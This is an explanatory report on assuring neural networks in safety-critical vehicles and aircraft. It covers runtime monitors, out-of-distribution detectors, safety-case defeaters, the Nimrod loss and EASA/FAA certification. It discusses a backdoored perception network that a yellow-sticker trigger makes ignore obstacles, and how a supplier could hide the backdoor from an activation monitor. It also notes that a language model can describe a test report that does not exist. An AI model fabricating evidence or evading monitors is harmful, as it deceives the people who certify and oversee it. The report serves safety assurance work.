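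Images are harder, because no single pixel is out of range when something strange appears. Out-of-distribution detection gives each image a score for how familiar it looks to the network. Liu and colleagues proposed a widely used score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020):

score = ln(e^*z*1 + e^*z*2 + … + e^*z**k*)

Each *z* is the network's raw output for one possible answer, before the network converts these outputs to probabilities. A low score suggests an unfamiliar image. Suppose the raw outputs for "obstacle" and "clear" are 10 and 5 for one image, and 1 and −4 for another. The network gives "obstacle" a probability of 99.3% for both images, because the probability depends only on the difference between the outputs. The scores are about 10 and 1, so the monitor could still reject the second image.

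Other detectors read the network's activations. Surprise adequacy, for example, measures how far they are from the activations on the training data. In principle, activations can reveal more than the output alone. Network B, the backdoored network in the earlier example, outputs 0 both for an empty road and for an obstacle with a yellow sticker, so a monitor that reads only the output can't tell them apart. If no reference image contained a sticker, the sticker unit would have been 0 for all of them, and a monitor that reads activations could flag a value of 1 even if nobody knew about the trigger. This would not work if the supplier had hidden the backdoor in units that ordinary images also activate.

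Benchmark results are less clear. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | What it reads | New objects that resemble familiar ones | Very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Outputs | 76% | 85% |
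| Energy score | Outputs | 76% | 89% |
| Distance to the nearest training activations | Activations | 71% | 90% |
| Distance from the average activations of each category | Activations | 55% | 74% |
| Energy score after removing small activations (ASH) | Both | 78% | 96% |

On the harder images, the best detector here, which uses activations, beats the simplest by only two points, and two others that use activations do worse than the simplest. Access to the network's internals therefore does not guarantee a better monitor. In 2024, Xu and colleagues raised the best figures to about 81% and 97% with another method that rescales activations. These tests also involve new kinds of object, whereas the truck may have more trouble with familiar objects in dust.

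A user still has to choose a threshold. Researchers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images. The truck's camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so at that setting the detector would reject about 1,800 ordinary images an hour. The truck could wait for several rejections in a row before stopping, but a harmless puddle might look strange in every image, and the truck travels another metre with each extra image. A looser threshold causes fewer needless stops but misses more unfamiliar objects. Rejecting inputs can itself be dangerous, as when SMIRK's anomaly detector discarded real pedestrians.

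No threshold will catch an obstacle that looks entirely familiar but that the network misses anyway.

### When the backup fails too

A monitor is much less useful if it fails for the same reason as the network. If the truck's monitor used the same camera, mud on the lens could blind both. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that shared software causes a similar problem. If the network and monitor use the same program to prepare their inputs, that program must meet the monitor's assurance level, and developers must also show that no failure in the network can disable the monitor. A detector that reads the network's activations is especially vulnerable to shared failures because it depends on the network it checks.

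Running a second copy of the same software doesn't protect against design faults, because both copies have them. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where these shared faults are the main concern and using different designs is the established defence. Different designs can still fail from the same cause, as when thick dust defeats both a laser scanner and a camera.

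Some tasks have no safe backup. A truck can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that keeps it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that repeatedly calculate a safe trajectory and return to the latest one if necessary. That works when engineers can define a safe trajectory. If a network's job is to distinguish soldiers from civilians, a monitor would have to make the same distinction to detect the network's errors, so the monitor would be just as difficult to specify. Refusing to answer is also a poor backup for a system that has to warn of an incoming missile.

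ASTM allows developers to make an operator the backup instead. In one of its examples, an automatic recovery function protects against a learning autopilot, and the pilot is a second layer of protection. A person alone is a much weaker backup. If the operator took three seconds to react, as in Pai's taxiing example, the truck would travel another 30 metres before braking, raising the trigger distance from 32 to 62 metres. A remote operator watching ten trucks would probably need longer.

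The X-62A's safety pilots were test pilots watching a single aircraft, and the safety trips stabilised it before handing them control. If the closing speed in the dogfights was 1,200 miles an hour, the pilots had little more than a second to react when the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued that anyone who tries to intervene in such combat will lose. If he is right, the Air Force can't count on a human backup in the combat drones that the programme is meant to support.

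### Watching the system in service

Nirujan and colleagues note that a change in a network's inputs can make it less accurate while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use remain normal. Someone therefore has to monitor the network's performance separately and decide in advance what will reopen the safety case.

The truck's backup can provide some of this evidence by recording a miss each time it stops for a real obstacle that the network failed to detect. Suppose 20 trucks each work 5,000 hours a year. They will meet about 10,000 obstacles, and a network at its limit of one miss in 1,000 will miss about ten. If the backup records 20 misses in a year, the network is probably worse than its limit, because a network at the limit would miss 20 or more only about once in 300 years. The log omits any obstacle that both the network and the backup missed, so investigators also need collision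 and near-miss reports.

Changes in conditions can give an earlier warning than misses do. More frequent dust alone could push the truck's network past its limit, and the quarry can track the share of dusty encounters without waiting for misses to accumulate. The quarry might agree on the following triggers.

| Trigger | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Dusty encounters exceed the share assumed in the ODD | The overall miss rate and the backup's independence |
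| The backup records more misses than the agreed limit | The network's requirement and test evidence |
| Needless stops increase | The monitor's threshold and the risk from sudden braking |
| A collision or near miss happens | The hazard analysis and the monitor's coverage |
| Someone changes the network, camera, scanner or brakes | All evidence that depends on the old part, including timing |

After a serious trigger, the trucks should slow down or stop until the reassessment is complete. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing mechanisms rarely connect these signals to the people accountable for a system or to its compliance evidence. The safety case should therefore name someone who receives the alerts and has the authority to take the trucks out of service.

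## How an assurance argument is challenged and how far it can be trusted

A monitor's records can show that the quarry's safety case needs review, but someone still has to judge whether the case is sound. The people who wrote it are badly placed to do this because they want the trucks to start work, and any hazard they didn't think of is also missing from the argument. Regulators therefore often expect an independent assessor who did not write the case and loses nothing by rejecting it.

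The assessor looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. One example is "Every verification image dates from before noon", which the developers can check. "Neural networks are unreliable" is too vague to be a defeater, because nobody could say what would answer it. The developers have to answer each defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or admit that a doubt remains. The decision-maker, who might be a regulator, a senior officer or the quarry's owner, then reads the remaining doubts and either signs to accept them or refuses.

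### One defeater, worked through

Suppose the safety case claims that "the verification data represent operation". The evidence is 3,000 encounters without a miss, all recorded in spring, 30 of them in dust. The assessor asks for the quarry's records and finds that in August one encounter in ten happens in dust. Her defeater is that dusty encounters are ten times as common in August as in the verification data.

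The developers reply that the network also had a perfect score in dust. This is true, but 30 successes support an upper bound of only one miss in ten. With a tenth of encounters in dust, misses in dust alone could reach one in every 100 encounters, which is ten times the limit.

The developers put obstacles on a closed road, have a lorry raise dust, and record 3,000 encounters in dust without a miss. They now have evidence that the network's miss rate is below about one in 1,000 both in dust and in clear air, so the proportion of dust no longer matters.

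The assessor then points out that dust from blasting is finer than dust from a lorry and stays in the air longer. Nobody can stage 3,000 blasts, so the developers propose to park the trucks for 20 minutes after each one. This reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because some dust may linger. The owner therefore receives the parking rule and a statement that nobody has shown the network can detect obstacles in blasting dust. She can weigh that statement against what she knows about her quarry, which she could not do with a statement that the data were "97% representative".

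The assessor never asked about yellow stickers, so nobody answered that defeater. A short list of residual doubts may mean that the case is sound or that the assessor did not search thoroughly.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case was about 18 months old.

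Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

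The Nimrod safety case listed the fire hazard as Hazard H73. According to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader admitted they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

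Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was an argument from operational data, and the quarry's assessor could have raised much the same defeater against it. The permanent refuelling modification was only added in about 1989, so the first 20 years were weak evidence about the risk of an overflow. A more direct warning came in November 2004, before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

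The people most likely to object to the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had no part in writing it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at the aircraft's home base contributed and very few knew the safety case existed. He also complains that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants padded them for "thud factor". Audits checked the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had earlier complained similarly to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

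Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to make them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety. That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

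The new name did not last, and some of the old problems returned. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* acknowledges that safety cases are too often a store of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim.

### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) is the best-known statement of this objection. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

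Nimrod is the usual example, but it supports only part of the objection. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the design flaws were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and military aircraft did not need safety cases until 2002. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to find those flaws. Nimrod's safety case was bad and clearly gave people false confidence, but his review does not show that the aircraft would have been safer without one.

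In a 2014 mailing-list debate among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern as being that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft for compliance would not have the same problem. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), reports that companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors approach them in the same way. This is one person's experience, but it gives some reason to doubt that a checklist would remove the bias, since an engineer who wants to finish a job can also tick boxes uncritically.

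Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject some criticisms, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only when everything else is finished, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hawkins also helped develop AMLAS, so this concession does not come from opponents of the method.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for counter-arguments, or defeaters, part of the assurance case. They describe it in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). The case's authors record each defeater and how they resolved it, so that a reviewer can see what they considered. The argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that the case's authors are confident no overlooked doubt would change the decision. Since some doubts always remain, somebody has to accept them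 consciously and on the record.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want to know whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One way to measure this is

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

A network that misses one obstacle in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss, and a network that misses one in 500 has about a 14% chance. The ratio is about 6.7, so a test with this result is useful evidence that the truck has the better network. The same test may have no weight as evidence that the network has no backdoor. If none of the obstacles had a yellow sticker, a backdoored network would do just as well as a clean one, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An author looking only for support could easily cite the test for both claims.

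Under these rules, whoever signed the Nimrod safety case should have seen a long list of open hazards, but the rules could not have ensured that anyone read it.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace* (2024), studied a system that detects the devices connected to an aircraft's electronics. The system met key objectives of EASA's development process, but when they built an assurance argument for it using the Overarching Properties, they found several defeaters in the machine learning. This is a single case study, but it suggests that a developer can follow a sound process and still have unanswered doubts.

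### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

In a NASA-sponsored study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 published sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners to find out whether assurance cases work. They identified seven benefits that supporters claim, and set out the evidence, counter-evidence and caveats for each. Surveys and interviews are a good way to learn why experienced people value assurance cases, but they can't show how many accidents the cases prevent, because practitioners rarely see what would have happened to the same system without one.

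Accident records are also weak evidence of whether safety cases work. After an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, the public inquiry led to a requirement for safety cases offshore. The government also changed the regulator, so any later fall in accidents could have more than one cause. Comparing industries is harder still. The Military Aviation Authority points out that airlines operate in a stable and well-understood context, while military aircraft do not. We therefore can't judge from the safety record of airliners whether their approach to certification would work for a military aircraft such as the Nimrod.

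Habli and colleagues observe that the same question is unanswered for most safety activities, which is fair but not very reassuring. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also cites Steinzor's criticism that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. No experiment on the method alone would settle this objection. If it is right, a good result in one country may not transfer to another with weaker regulators.

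An experiment on review would be easier than one on accidents. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, give them to assessors, and count how many the assessors find. This would at least test whether assessors can find flaws, which the rest of the system relies on them to do.

### Putting a probability on the argument

A decision-maker facing hundreds of claims would like a single number for confidence in the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 ways to calculate one. Most use either Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities through a diagram of dependencies, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. In each method, an analyst scores the evidence and a formula combines the scores into a confidence value for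 the top claim.

For each of the 12 techniques, Graydon and Holloway looked for a case where it gave an implausible answer, and they found one for nine. The other three lacked a suitable worked example to build on. One counterexample uses an argument that the developers have dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. The table gives the score for the top claim.

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Uncertainty |
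|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Unfavourable operating history added | 0.777 | 0.096 |
| Evidence for one hazard almost worthless | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The same weak evidence, with 19 other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

The technique treats the first three versions as acceptable. In the third, the evidence that the developers eliminated one hazard has a sufficiency of only 0.05. The top claim requires them to have dealt with every hazard, so it can't be more credible than the claim about that one. But the formula lets the evidence about the other 20 hazards make up for the weak evidence about this one. A safety case with a fire hazard like H73 left open could therefore score well.

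The last two rows describe the same system with the same evidence. The verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable only because the analyst divided up the hazards differently.

In another technique, doubts about the list of hazards barely affect the result. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique treats the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it gives the same result whether a system's most frequent failure has a severity of 10 or a billion.

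There was little evidence on the other side. Cyra and Górski tested their technique on 31 master's students. Its answers differed from the students' by about one step on a five-point scale, which is about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. Graydon and Holloway point out that the same data had been used to set the technique's parameters. Supporters of another technique surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey recorded reactions to the presentation and did not test the technique's accuracy.

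The techniques might work well on more ordinary arguments than these, but nobody had shown that they do. A safety case also most needs checking when something in it has gone badly wrong. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on such a technique when deciding which critical systems to deploy. They leave open whether one could be shown to be trustworthy, for example by giving repeatable results and predicting accidents.

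Probabilities can still be used lower down in the argument. The truck's miss rate is a probability supported by a test, but a figure for "confidence that the hazard list is complete" is usually only somebody's opinion, and calculating with it to three decimal places does not make it more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities in Assurance 2.0, but they argue that no single measure can capture confidence in a case.

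### Language models as authors and reviewers

Keeping a safety case up to date is tedious, especially when developers retrain a network every few weeks. Lee and colleagues propose a "builder" tool that would update the case automatically after each round of design or testing, and a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check the result. Language models are obvious candidates for both tasks.

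Some early evidence suggests that language models can help review assurance cases. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models to find defeaters in the assurance cases of two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and some feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. Two systems are too few to give an error rate that a regulator could use. Today's models are also much more capable than those of 2024, so the results may not describe them well.

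A useful error rate must cover both missed flaws and false objections. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, 20 of them flawed, and a model detects 80% of the flaws but wrongly objects to 10% of the sound claims. It will raise 16 real defeaters and 98 false ones, and miss four flaws. An assessor with time to check all 114 objections would find them valuable, but one in a hurry might start dismissing them.

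If the same model writes and reviews an assurance case, it may miss its own mistakes. Using a different model for the review would probably help, though two models trained on similar text could still miss the same mistakes. Human assessors should also open each cited test report, because a language model can convincingly describe a report that does not exist.

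## Approval in civil aviation

An aviation authority, such as EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States, decides whether to accept the remaining doubts about a civil aircraft's safety. For learned components, EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products, whereas the FAA agrees with each developer on how to assess a particular product and expects general standards to follow.

Pai's detector of No Entry signs is a useful example for both systems. It warns taxiing pilots of a sign ahead. The safety assessment classifies a faulty alert as a minor failure, which corresponds to design assurance level D, the least demanding level that still has objectives.

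### How much the system decides

EASA classifies an AI system by how much authority it has, not by how severe its failures would be. EASA (2026) sets out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains how the upper three divide further. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical version of the taxiing system at each level.

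| AI level | What the system does | Taxiing system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Logs signs for an airport survey |
| 1 | Assists people (1A), including with their decisions (1B) | Alerts the crew to a sign |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with people | Brakes while the pilots supervise |
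| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement; people can override 3A but not 3B | Taxis an aircraft with nobody aboard |

Automatic braking would move the system from AI level 1 to 2. It might also raise the assurance level, because a false alarm would do more harm. But even a system with little authority can be dangerous. If pilots have no time to check its advice before they follow it, a mistake in that advice could be as serious as one in a control system.

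### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down from the system's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the whole system. In 2020 a joint project between EASA and Daedalean adapted the V into a W, which goes down and up twice.

1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component, such as a recall of at least 90%, and for its data.
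2. They collect and label images, divide them into separate sets, and train the network.
3. They verify the trained network on images that the developers did not use. This is the middle peak of the W.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and develop that software and hardware under the existing standards.
5. They verify the installed network, and then the complete alerting system, against the original requirements.

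The second half is necessary because conversion can change the network. Suppose a detector meets its recall requirement with 91% on the developers' workstation, but falls short with 89% when the aircraft's computer stores the weights at lower precision. This could happen even if the conversion software had no bugs. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers cannot find such a loss by checking the software or hardware alone. They have to compare the trained network with the installed one while it runs in its wider system.

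### What EASA asks for

EASA's main guidance is a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers AI levels 1 and 2. It builds on learning assurance, the planned activities that show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The table paraphrases Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the main data management (DM) and learning management (LM) objectives.

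| Objective | What the developer has to do | Sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set requirements for the data's quality and verify that the data meet them | Check that the images include night and rain, and that the labels are right |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose suitable performance measures and apply them to independent data | Measure recall at airports that the training images did not show |
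| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if claiming credit for them | Record the version of every software library |
| LM-04 | Give a quantified limit on performance with new inputs | Bound the miss rate on future images |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion does not degrade the network | Compare the trained and installed versions |

LM-04 is probably the hardest of these to meet as written, since the simple generalisation bound is useless for large networks. The MLEAP project looked for practical ways to meet it. In practice, developers can combine theory with extensive tests, and the tests are likely to provide most of the evidence. The objectives are also only weakly connected to the earlier engineering. Werner and colleagues found that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the learned component.

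EASA also expects explanations of a network's behaviour. Pilots need operational explainability, which means enough information at the right moment to decide whether to trust an alert. Engineers and certifiers need development explainability to investigate and justify what the network does. For the sign detector, this could include attribution maps. If nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk. The developer should also record data in operation, partly for accident investigators.

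For now, EASA will not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, and it limits applications to offline supervised learning, in which training finishes before the network enters service. A developer can't get a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger conventional system. The alerting system could qualify at level D, but EASA would reject automatic braking if the safety assessment put it at level B, however well the network performed.

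### From guidance to rules

The concept papers are not rules, and EASA describes Issue 2 as a set of usable objectives but not definitive guidance. However, EASA can make such objectives binding on a particular product through a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the existing rules do not adequately cover. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), followed proposals to include neural networks in products under certification. It requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the first concept paper, and states that the existing rules for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions on explainability or ethics. EASA can also refer to the guidance in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how it will handle an unusual issue in one project.

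On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for general rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal has a three-month consultation and covers AI levels 1 and 2, with both supervised and unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled examples).

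Under the proposal, developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent them. They would also have to keep data sets independent, set measurable performance indicators, and monitor for deviations in service. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prohibits continuous learning in safety-related systems. A developer could still retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

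The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-related aviation. Taken literally, the second demand would rule out most neural networks, including the sign detector. EASA asks for explanations that suit the use and allows other safeguards where full understanding isn't possible. This is more practical, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides whether the safeguards are enough.

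NPA 2025-07 sets general requirements but does not connect them to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. A second proposal is meant to do that, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. It had probably not appeared by September 2026, because EASA's paper from that month lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says this version adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge.

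### A joint standard, still in draft

Developers still have to work out detailed methods for meeting the objectives. For conventional airborne software, those methods are in DO-178C, which EASA and the FAA accept. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that wrote the Statement of Concerns is drafting a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers assure as a single unit. In the sign detector, the constituent would include the network, the software that prepares the camera images, and probably the rule that confirms a sign after six detections in 12 images. If engineers assured only the network, they could miss a fault in the image preparation that made every sign too blurred to detect. A constituent can contain several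 pieces of software and hardware or be part of one piece.

SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of their standard to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Developers can use it only if the safety assessment produces an assurance level of C or below. The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but not human factors or information security. EASA's proposed rules cover unsupervised learning but this issue does not, so developers who use it would have to show compliance another way.

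The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it ties safety to performance above a threshold. A sign detector with a required recall of 90% could therefore count as correct while missing the sign in one image out of ten. This works only if somebody has justified the threshold, and Pai's 90% came from a calculation that assumed misses were independent.

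SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation on 1 August 2025. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but missed the June date. In late October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion document of worked use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

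Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA was worried the standard would arrive too late to support its new rules. The delay makes this outcome more likely. Developers can read the draft and prepare for the standard, but they can't yet rely on it as a published standard.

### Issue papers at the FAA

In the United States, the sign detector's developer would start by meeting with the FAA rather than by working through a list of objectives. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a 2024 web page on machine learning, states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency's roadmap from the same year still tells developers to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Where they are inadequate, the FAA and the developer work out a solution in an issue paper, which records a certification problem and how the developer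 will resolve it.

The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with networks that stay fixed after training and with low-risk uses, such as level D advice to pilots. It treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects developers to write requirements based on them and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The first two columns below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, and the third shows what each characteristic might mean for the sign detector.

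| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Share of labelled signs that the network finds |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Results on ordinary taxiways, and in snow if the ODD excludes snow |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of error in use | Miss and false alarm rates on new images |
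| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Effect of small changes in brightness |
| Data completeness | How well the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Images at every distance up to 85 metres |

An issue paper can fit the evidence closely to the product, but the next developer may not know what the FAA accepted last time. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both agencies to publish more detailed papers for common uses, which seems an easy improvement.

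### Collins's cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took this approach with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk case to concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

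Collins began with a white paper that covered

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- how the company collected and selected the data, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

The FAA reviewed this within its existing framework, and the two sides agreed how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment). The network still had to meet the normal requirements in full, even though it was only one part of the software.

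The FAA approved a means of compliance. The developer still has to produce the evidence for a particular piece of equipment and obtain approval for it. The project shows that the FAA will agree terms for a new machine learning algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, go further and say it shows that such algorithms can be certified under existing processes. They do not give the network's size or error rate, so an outsider can't judge how demanding the terms were.

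The function is also unusually easy to test. If the original algorithm is still available, Collins can presumably run it on any input to get the right answer. If the network and the algorithm didn't disagree significantly on any of three million realistic inputs, the zero-failure rule would bound the rate of significant disagreement at about one in a million. At 35 comparisons a second, the test would take a day. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every picture of a taxiway, so people would have to label the sign detector's test images. The Collins agreement is therefore a good precedent for networks that replace a known calculation, but a much weaker one for networks that interpret camera images.

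### Approvals since then

Several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, proposed rules and research but names no approved product. This is only weak evidence that EASA had approved none, because a policy summary could easily leave out an approved product.

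Daedalean has had more influence on EASA's process than most applicants, since its joint work with the agency produced the W-shaped learning assurance process. Issue 2 of the concept paper uses Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance system as an example. EASA included the examples to try out its objectives and applied the guidance to them only in part, so the system's inclusion doesn't amount to approval of a Daedalean product. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

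### The process or the finished model

The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating what they deploy. EASA has fewer reservations about a process standard because its own guidance already has much the same structure.

Suppose two companies submit sign detectors with the same weights. One has complete records of its data and training, and the other has lost them. The detectors will behave identically on the aircraft, which is the best argument for evaluating the finished model. But if both companies report 95% recall, only the first can show that its test images were not also in its training set. The second company's score may therefore be a poor guide to performance on new images. An authority could avoid this problem by testing both detectors on images that neither company had seen, though somebody would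 have to pay for a new collection whenever the old one leaked.

If a company trains two networks with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights, the networks may miss different signs even though their process records are equally good. Only examining the networks themselves can reveal the difference. Luettig and colleagues' aircraft system is a real example of this weakness, as it met key process objectives but still left several defeaters unanswered.

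In practice, both agencies ask for a mixture of process evidence and test results. EASA's objectives include performance on independent data, and Collins described its training process to the FAA. Their disagreement matters more when failures would have more serious consequences. Testing the finished product can support the limit for the sign detector's alerts, but not the limits for catastrophic failures, for which conventional aviation software relies heavily on process evidence. The FAA's emphasis on testing therefore suits the low-risk applications it is starting with, but would be difficult to extend to level A without stronger kinds of evidence about the model.

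Until the agencies agree, a developer who wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would benefit, propose that the agencies run joint pilot projects and accept more of each other's findings under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU. The agencies would benefit too, because they have little experience of such approvals and could learn from each other's cases.

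### Where internal evidence could fit

Evidence from inside a network fits more obviously into EASA's guidance. Development explainability calls for engineers to justify the model's behaviour, and the 2022 special condition lists guarantees against "unintended function" among the challenges. Evidence that no part of the sign detector responded to yellow stickers would be relevant to both. But developers can also satisfy EASA with additional safeguards, such as a monitor, so a lack of internal evidence does not necessarily prevent approval.

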